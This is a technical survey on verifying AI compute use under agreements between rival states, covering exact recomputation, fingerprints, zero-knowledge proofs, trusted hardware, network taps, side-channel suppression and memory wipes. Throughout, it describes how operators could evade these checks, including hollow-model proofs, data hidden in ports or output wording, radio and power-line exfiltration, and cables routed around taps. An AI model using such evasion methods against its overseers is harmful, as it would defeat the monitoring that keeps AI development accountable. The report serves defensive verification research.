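Hidden messages can pass as rounding differences only if the verifier cannot reproduce the rounding. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) argues that the verifier usually can, because a GPU rounds the same way every time under the same conditions. The only exceptions in the paper's tests were some routines for weights stored as integers, in which parallel parts of the chip add to a shared total in whatever order they finish.

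The operator has to record the GPU model, the exact weights in the number format used for serving, how the model is split across chips, the software versions, and the batch size at every step. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one number per step. If prefill and decode share a batch, the operator also has to record each request's phase and length.

Cankaya ran models from the Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM families with ordinary software. Under fixed conditions, repeated runs gave identical numbers, except with some integer models. He also ran a Qwen model with 7 billion weights ten times on each of seven Nvidia GPUs. The results never varied on any one GPU and were the same on an H100 as on an H200. They differed between chip generations, so a verifier needs hardware of the same generation or a program that emulates it.

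Cankaya wrote such a program, which runs on an ordinary processor. It copies four sources of rounding:

1. **The arithmetic units.** On an A100, each unit adds eight products to a running total at once and cuts off any digits beyond a fixed width. The program does the same, with separate settings for each generation of chip.
2. **Exponentials and square roots.** GPUs approximate these functions. Cankaya fed the possible inputs through the chip and saved its answers, which take up 4 gigabytes for the exponential alone.
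3. **The order of addition.** Nvidia's software picks a routine according to the size of the matrices. The program looks up the choice in a catalogue made once for each type of GPU.
4. **Saving to memory.** The GPU shortens numbers to 16 bits when it stores them between stages, so the program shortens them at the same points.

In a test on Qwen3-4B, the program matched all 71 million intermediate values in one attention block on an A100. It also reproduced the whole model on that chip for inputs of 32 and 250 tokens. On an H100, it failed for an input of 100 tokens because Nvidia's software switched to a proprietary routine, and 38 per cent of one operation's results differed. The program does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which include most frontier models.

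The operator can keep running its ordinary software at full speed. It can instead use routines that round the same way at every batch size. These reduced throughput by about 20 per cent in earlier work, although DeepSeek reports little overhead for its V4 model.

Cankaya estimates how much computation the verifier would need for a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. Checking 3,200 sequences of 6,000 tokens would give a 96 per cent chance of catching an operator that misreports 0.1 per cent of its records. About three server processors could do the basic arithmetic in a day, but he expects imitating the GPU to take at least ten times as much computation. Longer sequences and larger samples could require hundreds of processors even before that increase.

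An exact match also provides evidence about the hardware, because different chips produce different rounding errors. In *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2024) used a model's outputs to identify the GPU that served it, with 84 to 100 per cent accuracy when they had full access to the model. But the evidence about batch size has gaps. Cankaya found that prefill gave the same numbers at every batch size for inputs longer than about 4,000 tokens, and that decode sometimes gave the same numbers at neighbouring batch sizes. In those cases, an operator could add an undeclared request without changing the numbers.

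Exact recomputation looks like the better choice for an agreement that has to prevent smuggling, since statistical tests always leave some room for hidden data. But Cankaya mainly showed that honest runs repeat exactly, and did not test the method against an operator trying to cheat. Prefill and decode also round differently, so a verifier using GPUs would probably have to repeat the decode steps in their original batches and lose the speed advantage of a single pass. A customer who only wants to know whether a company is serving a cheaper version of a model can use the statistical test, which tolerates different hardware.

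### Smaller fingerprints

An operator can make checking easier by saving a little information about the model's activations, the intermediate values it calculates for each token. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) records the largest values in the last layer, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. Saving all of that layer's values for Llama 3.1 8B would take about 1,000 times as much space. The verifier runs the text through the declared model and compares the resulting values with the saved ones. The paper reports no errors in tests that changed the model, the prompt or the numerical precision.

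*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes how Prime Intellect used this method to check rollouts from machines it did not control. Checking was up to 100 times as fast as generating, and checking only a random sample of batches could save more time. Machines received rewards for valid batches and penalties for invalid ones, so cheating was risky even when most batches went unchecked.

Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC's single threshold misses subtle changes such as quantization (storing numbers in fewer bits), but that its fingerprints can reveal quantization if the verifier sets a separate threshold for each model. Their own method reduces each token's activations to a few random weighted sums, which the operator and verifier both calculate from a shared seed. It detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly from two tokens, compared with about 300 for the gap test. To detect the 8-bit cache in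 Qwen3-30B-A3B, it needed about 0.3 bytes per token on matching hardware and 7 when the operator used an A100 and the verifier an H200. TOPLOC needed 0.6 and 32 bytes per token in the same two cases.

Fingerprints can show that the declared model processed the text of a rollout, but not that it wrote the text. An operator can take text from anywhere, run it through the model and save genuine fingerprints. To confirm that the model wrote the text, the verifier also has to check the choice of tokens against the seed. The INTELLECT-2 project included a separate check on sampling for this reason.

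All these methods require someone to rerun the model with its weights. Jin and colleagues reduce the work by extending their block checks to inference, so a customer can have just a few layers recomputed.

*Wave* (Xu, Gong et al., 2026) instead uses a GPU's performance counters to check claims about the model the GPU is running. Its published software tests claims about a model's maximum size and measures how much collecting the counters slows inference on an H100 and two consumer GPUs. The counters reflect the model's architecture, so they probably cannot distinguish the declared model from a fine-tuned copy with the same architecture. The GPU's owner could also forge them.

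## Can the checks be done without exposing weights, data or users' text?

A verifier that reruns a sample of training or inference needs the model's weights, and usually the training data or customers' conversations too. Hashes keep these files secret until the verifier picks a record to check, but then someone has to redo the calculation with the real files.

The operator has the most to lose from exposure. Anyone who copies the weights gets the result of the training run without paying for it. The training data, architecture and training methods are trade secrets too, and the operator may have promised customers that nobody will read their text. The verifier also has to hide which records it will check, because an operator that knew could falsify the others. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, adds that an auditor's tests may contain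 sensitive or even classified material.

The operator has three main ways to do the calculation without showing the verifier the files. It can attach a cryptographic proof to the result, run the calculation inside a processor that the verifier trusts, or bring the files to a cluster that both sides have inspected.

### How a calculation becomes a proof

A zero-knowledge proof shows that the operator did a calculation correctly but doesn't reveal the private numbers in the calculation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes how this works for a neural network.

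1. **Translate the model into equations.** The operator converts the weights to whole numbers and rewrites the model as equations modulo a large prime. A matrix multiplication becomes many multiplications and additions. Exponentials and similar functions become lookups in a table of permitted inputs and outputs.
2. **Commit to the numbers.** The operator commits to the weights and to intermediate results.
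3. **Answer random challenges.** The verifier picks random numbers, and the operator has almost no chance of answering correctly unless the equations hold.

Every entry in a matrix product is a long sum, so many systems use a method called sumcheck for the challenges. Suppose the operator has committed to the numbers 3, 1, 4 and 2 and claims that they add up to 10. The formula *f*(*x*, *y*) = 3 + *x* − 2*y* gives these four numbers when *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1. The operator adds the formula's values at *y* = 0 and *y* = 1 and sends the result, 4 + 2*x*. The verifier tries *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, gets 4 and 6, and checks that they add up to 10.

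The verifier then picks a random *x*, say 5, for which the expression gives 14. The operator now has to show that *f*(5, 0) + *f*(5, 1) = 14. It sends 8 − 2*y*, which is 8 at *y* = 0 and 6 at *y* = 1. The verifier picks *y* = 7, gets −6, and uses the commitment to confirm that *f*(5, 7) is −6.

An operator that claimed a total of 11 would have to send a different line at the start. Two different lines cross at most once, so a random *x* would almost certainly carry the error into the next round, and the final check would fail. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms needs only 30 rounds. Real systems also mask the messages, because an expression like 4 + 2*x* reveals something about the hidden numbers.

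Proofs are easy to check but slow to produce, because the numbers can be 256 bits long instead of 16 and the proof has to account for every intermediate result. Xia and colleagues report that one LoRA step on a model with 7 billion weights allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, which fits on one chip only because the software handles the layers one at a time.

### What proofs have cost so far

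*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZKAudit, an early system for proving that committed weights came from training on committed data. An auditor can then request another calculation on the same data and weights, such as a search for copyrighted pictures, and receive the result with a proof.

ZKAudit hides the weights and the data but reveals the model's architecture. For a small image classifier, proving one training step on one image took 47.5 to 328 seconds, depending on the numerical precision, and checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. Training with whole numbers lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points on three image datasets. A copyright check of about 1,000 flower photographs cost $108.

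Language models are much larger. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is harder to prove than inference because it runs for so long, carries state from step to step and often involves randomness. Xia and colleagues timed two recent systems on A100s.

| What the operator proves | Model | Time to prove | Compared with the plain calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer reading 1,024 tokens | Llama 2, 7B | 34 seconds | 341 times |
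| One layer reading 2,048 tokens | Llama 2, 7B | 48 seconds | 249 times |
| One LoRA step on 64 tokens | 7B | 38 seconds | 5,000 times |
| One LoRA step on 2,048 tokens | 7B | 253 seconds | 11,100 times |
| One LoRA step on 2,048 tokens | 13B | 327 seconds | Not measured |

At that speed, a proof for all 32 layers of the Llama model would take about 25 minutes for a single prompt. But inference proofs are improving quickly. Xia and colleagues also list the company Attestable's claim that it can prove 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B on one H100. An H100 doing 400 trillion FLOP per second could process roughly 6,500 prompt tokens per second with a model that size, so proving is still about 120 times slower than prefill.

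Proving every step of a frontier training run would be impractical at these rates. If full training had the lowest of the LoRA overheads, 5,000 times, Llama 3.1 405B's 30.84 million chip-hours would become 154 billion, or more than 1,000 years on the 16,384 chips Meta used. Xia and colleagues suggest committing to the whole run as it happens and proving only randomly chosen steps.

Fine-tuning runs are short enough to prove in full. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgul, Borg and colleagues, 2025) combines the proofs of individual steps into one proof that a model came from a known starting point, a committed dataset and declared settings. Xia and colleagues report that this method takes 17 to 31 seconds per step.

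*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests the finished model instead of proving the training. The developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses some texts, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. For 512 tokens, the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds to prove on models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds on one with 13 billion. A longer training run doesn't add to the work of proving, but the proof also contains no evidence of the run's length, so it can't help enforce a compute threshold. It could help check whether a model had memorised a particular text, which is one of the tests Choi and colleagues use on training records.

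### A valid proof from a hollow model

Gong, Liu and Li found in *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) that an operator can produce a valid proof of inference while doing much less computation than the declared model seems to need. The operator commits to weights that make most of a large model redundant, so a smaller model gives exactly the same answers. The operator then serves customers with the smaller model and produces proofs for the larger one.

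In one test, a model with 6 layers passed as one with 12 layers and twice the width. This did not change the operator's serving costs, although a real model of the declared size took 2.4 times as long as the 6-layer model to read a prompt and 3.1 times as long to write an answer. The proofs took nearly five times as long to produce as those for the small model, but an operator that has to prove only a few sampled answers could accept the extra time.

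The cryptography worked correctly. A proof of inference establishes that the committed weights, run through the declared architecture, produce this output. It doesn't establish that all the arithmetic contributed to the output, or that the operator performed all of that arithmetic when answering the customer. The finding applies only when the weights are secret.

The paper's reviewers doubted that cheating would be very profitable, since customers tend to judge a model by its answers rather than its size. Cheating could matter more in compute accounting. An operator might declare that its chips spent all their time generating answers with the large model, and support this with valid proofs. If cheating saved as much time as it did in the experiment, about two-thirds of the declared time would be free for undeclared work.

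Gong and colleagues don't expect a simple fix, because an operator who had to prove that the weights are not zero could probably find less obvious kinds of redundancy. They suggest testing how the model behaves or running it on trusted hardware.

These inference proofs also treat the architecture, prompt and answer as public. That suits a customer checking its own answer, but an outsider verifying other people's conversations would need a version that commits to the text without revealing it.

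### Proving samples of a frontier run

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a way to prove pre-training with less computation, in which the operator would prove only a sample of the numbers in a few pieces of the run.

1. Before training, the operator commits to a specification of the training step, the starting weights and the dataset. The specification stays private.
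2. During training, the chips hash six sets of intermediate results per layer in every step. A network tap owned by the verifier hashes the traffic between machines.
3. The verifier picks a step. The operator reruns it on its own GPUs and feeds the results into a proof program.
4. The program confirms that these results match the earlier hashes, then recalculates randomly chosen entries. Checking 4,605 entries of a matrix leaves a chance of about 10^−20 of missing an error that affects 1 per cent of them.

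The tap is essential because without it the operator could invent a consistent record of a run that never happened. The proof would also use the GPU's own number format and rounding, whereas earlier systems prove a whole-number approximation of the computation. The verifier would learn little about the model beyond its number of layers and approximate size.

Only a small part of this exists. The table separates the measurements from the projections.

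| Part of the proposal | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making GPU results repeat exactly | 1.6–8.2% slower training | Measured on a 7B model and 8 H100s |
| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% slower training | Estimate (a trial routine added 1.6–3.3%) |
| Proving one step of Llama 3.1 405B | 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs, about $14,000 | Estimate |
| A mix of checks over a whole run | About $326,000 | Estimate |
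| A proof of concept ready to deploy | About 36 months | Estimate |

The measured slowdown grew with the length of the texts, and it would be worse for models split among the chips of one machine. The settings that made traffic between those chips repeatable cut its bandwidth by 64 to 89 per cent, so Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose writing new software to handle it.

The $326,000 cost also depends on proving only ten complete steps. Proving 300 random steps, as many as in the earlier spot-checks, would cost about $4.3 million, which is still only about 4 per cent of the $100 million training budget the paper assumes.

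The larger uncertainty is whether the proofs can be built. Nobody has proved a full backward pass in a GPU's own number format, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call doing so the riskiest step in their plan. Their first target is a model with just a million weights. The design does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or runs spread over several sites, so it leaves out much of current frontier training.

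### Trusting a processor

A trusted execution environment replaces the proof with a signed statement called an attestation. When a program starts in the protected area, the processor hashes it, then uses a key that the manufacturer built into the chip to sign the hash and a fresh random number from the verifier. The verifier then knows that a genuine chip is running a particular program. If that program compares records and returns only "match" or "no match", the verifier can use the answer without seeing the records.

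The attestation does not show that the program is free of mistakes, or what the site's other chips are doing. It also requires trust in the company that made the chip and manages its keys. That is a serious problem between states, because only a few companies make such chips.

These methods are attractive mainly because they are faster than proofs. Recording the evidence for the block checks by Jin and colleagues added only 11 to 36 per cent to training time, and Gong and colleagues note that the H100 and B200 can run a whole model in a protected mode with modest overhead. However, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, current systems are generally impractical for frontier models whose weights take up several terabytes.

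Physical attacks are the main weakness when the operator owns the machine. An owner can open the case, attach probes to the memory connections, or disturb the power supply until the chip makes an exploitable error. If this reveals the signing key, the owner can sign a false statement that a program ran, and the statement will still pass the verifier's remote check. A state could practise on as many spare chips as it liked. Jin and colleagues leave such attacks out of their study.

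Better enclosures could help. Petrie and colleagues propose a sealed device that would erase its signing key if anyone tampered with it, and could also destroy the AI chip. They want the design to be open source so that rival states can examine it, but acknowledge that the states would also have to monitor the supply chain. Existing chips have no such enclosure.

### A cluster that both sides inspect

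Repeating the training on a neutral cluster, as Shavit proposes, would remove the need to rely on a chip's signature. The cluster could be kept in a guarded, radio-shielded room with no outside network connection. Both sides would examine the building, the machines and the checking program.

The operator would bring the sampled records in on encrypted drives. The cluster would hash them, confirm that they matched the operator's earlier commitments, and repeat the calculation. The only output to leave would be an answer that both sides had agreed on in advance, such as "all 300 segments match". Representatives of both sides could read the message before releasing it at a fixed time, so that its timing wouldn't reveal how long the calculation took. The drives would stay inside or be destroyed.

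A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit, whereas the weights of Llama 3.1 405B contain about 6.5 trillion bits. Even a thousand such answers would reveal almost nothing about the weights. But a single bit can be valuable if it answers a question like "Does this model use a certain training method?", so the two sides have to agree on the questions as well as the form of the answers.

Neither side has to trust the other's chips. Each could supply half of the machines, run every check on both halves, and accept an answer only when the halves agree. A rigged chip that changed a result would cause a mismatch, and one that stored the operator's weights could not send them out of the room. Chips of different designs round differently, so the two sides would need either to allow for small differences between results or to use software that reproduces the rounding, as Cankaya's does for inference.

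The computing is manageable. At the speeds estimated earlier for Llama 3.1 405B, 128 H100s could repeat 300 segments of ten steps each in about 27 days. Moving the data would be harder, since the weights and optimizer state from the start and end of all 300 segments total about 2.9 petabytes. There appears to be no published test of such a cluster shared by two parties that distrust each other, so it is hard to judge how often they would disagree about a result or accuse each other of tampering.

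| Route | What the two sides must trust | Cost so far | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of inference | The cryptography and the software that checks proofs | 249–341 times the plain calculation, for one layer | 31B |
| Proof of training | The same | 5,000–11,100 times, for LoRA | 13B |
| Trusted execution environment | The chip's maker and its protection against the owner | 11–36% more training time, plus the checks | 14B |
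| Jointly inspected cluster | Their own inspectors and the sealed room | Roughly that of the work repeated | None |

For an agreement between rival states, the cluster looks like the best option for now. It works with existing chips and should work with models of any size. Proofs would be more convenient, because nobody would have to travel or move petabytes of data, but they still take far too much computation for full training.

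### What do the sensors themselves reveal?

Power meters and traffic counters seem much safer for the operator, because they don't record weights or text. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes their coarse picture of activity as a possible advantage where states worry about commercial secrets. They aren't fully "content-agnostic", though, because Kimpson and colleagues found that the energy per operation depends partly on the values of the data. A power signal therefore carries some information about the numbers inside the chip.

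The architecture is probably easier to recover than the data. In the earlier example of Llama 3.1 8B reading 4,096 tokens, each of the 32 layers takes about 5 milliseconds. If a current probe or an antenna picked up that repeating pattern, an observer could count the layers. A chip running at 400 trillion FLOP per second does about 2 × 10^12 FLOP in 5 milliseconds. Each weight takes about 2 FLOP per token, so with 4,096 tokens, a layer has about 240 million weights and the whole model has about 7.8 billion. The observer has to guess the number of tokens and the chip's speed, but an engineer at a rival company could estimate both well.

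Slower sampling would not solve this for a probe on a single chip. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the phases of training differ most clearly below 200 cycles per second, and the layers in this example repeat at about that rate. Filtering out the layers might therefore remove much of the evidence of training too. A site meter reveals less, because the tracker that Kimpson and colleagues designed can work with two readings a second, which is far too few to show individual layers. Those readings would still show when large jobs start and stop and how long their steps take.

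Mixture-of-experts models create a risk for users' text. A small network sends each token to a few of many "experts", and the choice depends on the text. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that the pattern of traffic between chips depends on this routing, because the experts often sit on different chips. Someone who recorded only where the data went, not its contents, would still learn something about the text.

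Records of which experts process each token could reveal a lot about users' text. A layer that picks 8 of 256 experts has about 4 × 10^14 possible choices, or 48 bits per token, while identifying one of Llama 3.1's 128,000 possible tokens takes only 17 bits. Many of these choices never occur in practice, and similar tokens may go to the same experts, so the routing would not always identify the token. A busy server also mixes many users' tokens, and totals for a batch of a thousand tokens reveal much less about any one token than separate records would.

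The sensor could analyse its own readings inside a sealed box and send out only an alarm or a score. A network tap could send out only hashes, provided each is computed with a secret random number, as in a cryptographic commitment. The operator would need to inspect the box, as with any other sensor beside its chips. The verifier would not have the raw recordings, so it could not reanalyse them after discovering a new way to disguise a workload, unless the box stored them so that both sides were needed to unlock them.

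## Can a verifier rule out undeclared work on the same machines?

A verifier that reruns a sample of an operator's declared work can learn that the record is accurate, but not that it is complete. If serving customers took only 6,000 of the operator's 10,000 chips, the other 4,000 could have been training a secret model.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* considers using 100 GPUs to make zero-knowledge proofs about the work of 200,000 others serving a model with 13 billion weights. It estimates that if all of a day's proofs passed, the verifier could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.028 per cent of the logged requests broke the rules. That limit does not cover work left out of the log, however many logged requests the verifier checks.

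A verifier can guard against undeclared work either by stopping its results from leaving the machines, which makes most such work pointless, or by showing that the chips had no time or memory left for it.

### One request from start to finish

Cankaya's end-to-end design, which he wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses both. It assumes the operator and the verifier are rival states. The AI servers are in guarded groups of perhaps a few hundred chips, and every cable connecting a group to the outside passes through the verifier's tap. A customer's question would go through five stages.

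1. **Capture.** The question arrives along a tapped cable and the answer leaves the same way. The tap hashes all the traffic in groups of packets, without separating this request from other customers' requests or from file transfers.
2. **Commitment.** The hashes leave on an optical fibre, and a glass splitter gives both sides the same copy. The operator calculates the hashes again from its own record of the traffic to confirm that the tap sent out nothing else. The verifier keeps the hashes. The operator keeps the traffic and a manifest showing which hashes belong to which request.
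3. **Challenge.** At any later time, the verifier picks hashes at random and sends its choice down a one-way link into a sealed facility inside the data centre. The operator supplies the matching traffic and the details needed to rerun the work.
4. **Evaluation.** The facility holds at least three sets of computers. The operator trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party supplies the last. Each set checks the hashes, reruns the request on the declared model and tests whether it broke any rules.
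5. **Answer.** If the computers agree, both sides receive a short answer in a form they chose beforehand. When there is no problem, it might contain only the hashes that the verifier picked.

The GPUs that do the rerun don't have to be trustworthy. A small, simple computer gives them the inputs but withholds the operator's declared output, so a rigged GPU can't fake a match.

Three things can interrupt the process. If the operator can't produce traffic that matches a hash, it has failed the check. If the rerun gives a different result, the operator may have lied about the work, but a technical fault is also possible. If the computers disagree, no answer leaves the room and both sides investigate. A rigged computer could leak one bit of information each time it deliberately causes a disagreement, so the two sides would have to agree on a maximum number of faults.

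The design does not specify how to investigate a mismatch, which may be one of the harder problems. An investigation would have to distinguish software bugs from cheating, because an operator that could blame every mismatch on a bug would have little to fear, and treating every bug as cheating would soon wreck the agreement.

### A gateway for everything that enters or leaves

Hashing the traffic does not stop an operator from hiding data in it. For example, the computer that opens an internet connection can choose the connection's port number fairly freely. Choosing between 5000 and 5001 sends one bit, so 1,000 connections a second could carry about 10 megabytes a day.

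*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that would remove such channels. The gateway replaces the freely chosen numbers with random ones. Each side commits to a number before both reveal theirs, and the gateway combines them, so that neither side can pick the result alone and use it to send messages. The gateway also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries no information. It then hashes the contents and sends the hashes to the verifier.

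The gateway is meant to keep the results of hidden work, such as the weights of a secretly trained model, from leaving the building. It does not prevent the work itself.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate the outgoing traffic for a site with 100,000 GPUs that each write 2,000 tokens per second. Each token is sent with about 200 bytes of formatting, for a total of 40 gigabytes per second. Storing a year of this traffic would take 1,260 petabytes of disk space and cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a site. The actual storage and cost could be far lower, because the operator could compress the formatting or rebuild it when needed.

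The operator also has to prevent the verifier from identifying short pieces of text by hashing likely candidates. A chip built for Bitcoin mining could test enough combinations in a month to recover about seven tokens of ordinary text. Hashing 100 packets together would prevent this.

Some channels for leaking data would remain. An operator could disguise a message as a series of hardware failures by choosing where each answer breaks off, but at normal failure rates this would carry only about 1,000 bits a day. The wording of the answers could carry much more. Rinberg and colleagues measured the leakage possible when a verifier's reruns reproduce outputs only approximately. From that measurement, Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 200,000 GPUs at full capacity could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The gateway therefore needs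 reruns that reproduce the outputs exactly, or very nearly so.

Incoming traffic is harder to control because customers can write whatever they like. The gateway records their prompts but does not limit what an operator could hide in them, so instructions and data for undeclared work could still get in.

### Outside links and internal links

A tap on a site's outside links records what goes in and comes out. A tap on the internal links records parts of the computation, but it has to handle far more data. The table gives estimates from Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, which compares the cost of each kind of tap with the cost of the whole site.

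| Link | What it carries | What a tap could capture | Share of site cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site to outside world | Prompts, answers and commands | Everything | About 0.01% |
| Chips to storage | Training data, weights and checkpoints | Probably hashes of everything | 0.3–0.5% |
| Chip to chip, optical | Gradients and intermediate results | Random samples | 0.2–1.5% |
| Chip to chip, copper | The same, within a rack | Nothing without the manufacturer's help | No estimate |

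The outside links are cheap to tap because text uses little bandwidth. Cankaya expects about 600 gigabits per second from 200,000 GPUs, a rate per chip close to the gateway paper's. Even with 100 times that traffic, the parts for tapping the links would cost $885,000, compared with about $9.3 billion for xAI's Colossus 1 data centre. The 100-fold margin matters because nobody has published measurements of all the traffic on such a link, which also includes software updates, file transfers and remote logins.

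A verifier would need only the outside taps if they missed nothing. Internal taps are a backup in case some traffic gets past them. They would also expose some hidden training directly, because an operator would have to explain the gradients passing between its chips. Unlike a traffic cap, internal taps would not slow the work down.

Their coverage is shrinking, however, because manufacturers are connecting more chips with copper, which a glass splitter can't tap. Cankaya expects taps on copper links to take at least a year to reach manufacturing, with help from the companies that make the switches or signal boosters. Google also connects some of its chips in groups of more than 9,000. If the verifier tapped only the links between groups, an entire frontier training run could take place inside one group without crossing a tap.

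### Signals that bypass the cables

Taps are of little use if data can leave by another route. Researchers have used radio waves from ordinary memory chips to send 100,000 bits per second through a 15-centimetre concrete wall. Others have used purpose-built ultrasound equipment to send 17 million bits per second through 6 centimetres of steel. Power cables and cooling pipes can also carry signals.

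MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) proposes limiting these channels to a few kilobits per second, which should be much cheaper than blocking them completely. The design relies on a standard formula for the most data a channel can carry:

*C* = *B* × log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

Here *C* is the capacity in bits per second, *B* is the bandwidth, *S* is the signal strength and *N* is the noise strength. A 1 GHz band is limited to 1,000 bits per second when the signal is about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise.

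The verifier can weaken the signal with metal enclosures, filters on the power cables and air gaps between racks, and raise the noise with jamming equipment. Because the verifier controls the jammer, it can still listen for hidden transmitters by switching the jammer off for an instant or by subtracting the known noise from its recordings. Inspectors would also take some servers apart to look for equipment that shouldn't be there.

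At 5 kilobits per second, sending out the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model would take more than three years. Text is much smaller, and at 2 bytes per token the same channel could carry about 27 million tokens a day. That is a tiny fraction of what several hundred chips can generate, but plenty for an encryption key or the results of an experiment.

MIRI estimates that the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for each group of eight racks, or 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of the price of the racks. This excludes guards and inspections, and destroying ten racks to examine them would cost tens of millions of dollars. The design came from a three-week study, and nobody has built it. Its weakest point may be the power cables. Existing filters let through slow signals, and the 64 cables in each group could together carry 640 kilobits per second or more, over 100 times the target. The design therefore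 depends on the jamming working as well as its author expects.

### Was there time for anything else?

Even if a verifier traps the results, an operator could still use its chips for secret work with small outputs, or look for a channel the verifier missed. The compute accounting that Scher and Thiergart described would limit the secret work itself.

The verifier reruns a random sample of the declared requests and measures how much chip-time they need. It then scales the result up to all the declared requests and compares the total with the chip-time available. Suppose 10,000 chips offer 240,000 chip-hours in a day. If the verifier reruns one request in 10,000 and this takes 20 chip-hours, the declared work accounts for about 200,000 chip-hours. The remaining 40,000 could keep almost 1,700 chips busy all day on something else.

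*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that a verifier should account for more than 95 per cent of the computation, because a state might well keep 5 per cent of its chips in secret data centres. Intelligence agencies' estimates of hidden weapons stocks have typically been off by about 15 per cent, so they could miss that many chips. Once less than 5 per cent of the declared capacity is unexplained, hidden work there adds little to what the secret data centres could already do.

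An honest company might find 95 per cent hard to reach, because its customers send fewer requests at night. It would need to run other declared work during those hours or give the verifier a way to confirm that the chips were idle. A power meter could help confirm this, but the operator can vary how much energy each operation takes, so the verifier cannot account for the chips' work from power readings alone.

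The calculation also depends on batch size. Small batches take more chip-time per answer, so an operator could claim to have used them, actually run larger ones, and use the time saved for hidden work. Exact reruns could usually expose this. The verifier would also have to track arithmetic and memory use separately, since decode can leave the arithmetic units mostly free for other work.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* includes this kind of accounting but gives no results. It refers to other researchers' work, which was unpublished at the time.

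### Filling the memory

A second, undeclared model takes up memory. If the verifier can fill a machine's entire memory with its own data, it overwrites anything the operator had hidden there.

In a proof of secure erasure, the verifier sends a short starting number, which the machine uses to calculate enough data to fill its memory. The verifier then tests the stored data and times the replies, as in Monfared and colleagues' memory probe. A machine that kept a hidden model in memory would have to recalculate the missing data and would answer too late.

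The main design problem is deciding how hard to make that recalculation. *Memory Wipes*, from Amodo Design, assumes that a reply takes one millisecond. The processor it uses can calculate about 40,900 hashes in that time, so the design requires at least 65,536 hashes to replace any stored value. This requirement makes the wipe much slower, because most of the values calculated along the way are too easy to reproduce and have to be discarded.

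The engineers first ran the method on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, and erased more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of working memory as well as an attached drive. They then measured how fast a server with H200 chips could generate the data. They used those speeds to estimate that wiping the working memory of one GB200 tray, a current type of AI server, would take 43 minutes.

Disks are the bottleneck. A drive with an advertised speed of 4,000 megabytes per second averaged about 160 over a full terabyte. At that rate, writing the 15 terabytes in a GB200 system would take more than 24 hours, though using several drives in parallel might reduce this. Both GB200 figures are extrapolations, and samdorey corrected an earlier version that left out one of the security requirements.

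The verifier also has to wipe everything at once, or the operator could move hidden data from one device to another. A small amount of memory has to stay unwiped to keep the operating system and drivers running. samdorey expects to get this below one gibibyte, which is still enough for a model with about a billion weights. Network switches also have memory, and the engineers have not yet worked out how to wipe it.

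How often a verifier would need to wipe the machines depends on how fast a secret model could be reloaded. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* calculates that a 3-gigabyte model would take about eight hours to reload under a cap of 100 kilobytes per second. To rule out much smaller models too, it calls for a wipe every few minutes, which is impossible when each wipe takes 43 minutes. Wiping every eight hours would give much weaker protection and idle the chips for about 9 per cent of the time, plus the time needed to reload the declared model.

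A less disruptive alternative is to test memory while the chips are working, by requesting random pieces of the declared model. The verifier would have to tell whether each reply came from the chip's own server or a neighbouring machine, and the response times differ by only one or two microseconds. Nobody seems to have demonstrated this test in an AI data centre yet.

### How the six layers back each other up

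Each of these measures could fail, so Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Each layer has a different weakness, and a full version of any one is meant to verify compliance by itself.

| Layer | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Most detailed view of what ran | The chip's maker may not be trustworthy |
| Network taps | Can work with existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
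| Power meters and similar sensors | Can work with existing chips | Probably need separate trusted clusters for analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Simple and nearly ready to use | Depend on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Simple, with precedents | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | A state may be able to act alone | Other states can't easily check the findings |

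Suppose an operator runs a secret cable around a network tap. The tap records nothing unusual, but the hidden work uses electricity, and a power meter may record more than the declared work would use. Even if the hidden work is too small for the meter to detect, the operator still needs technicians to install the cable and engineers to run the job. Any of them might report it or give an inconsistent answer in an interview. The staff and intelligence layers can also cover sites that have no taps or meters.

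If each layer had a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation and the layers were independent, three layers would catch it 88 per cent of the time and six would catch it 98 per cent of the time. The real layers are less independent than that. Taps and sensors both depend on inspectors to protect the equipment and on a trusted cluster to analyse the results, so an operator that corrupted the inspectors or the cluster could weaken both layers. Interviews and whistleblowers would both reveal little if a state frightened its engineers into silence.

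### What exists in late 2026

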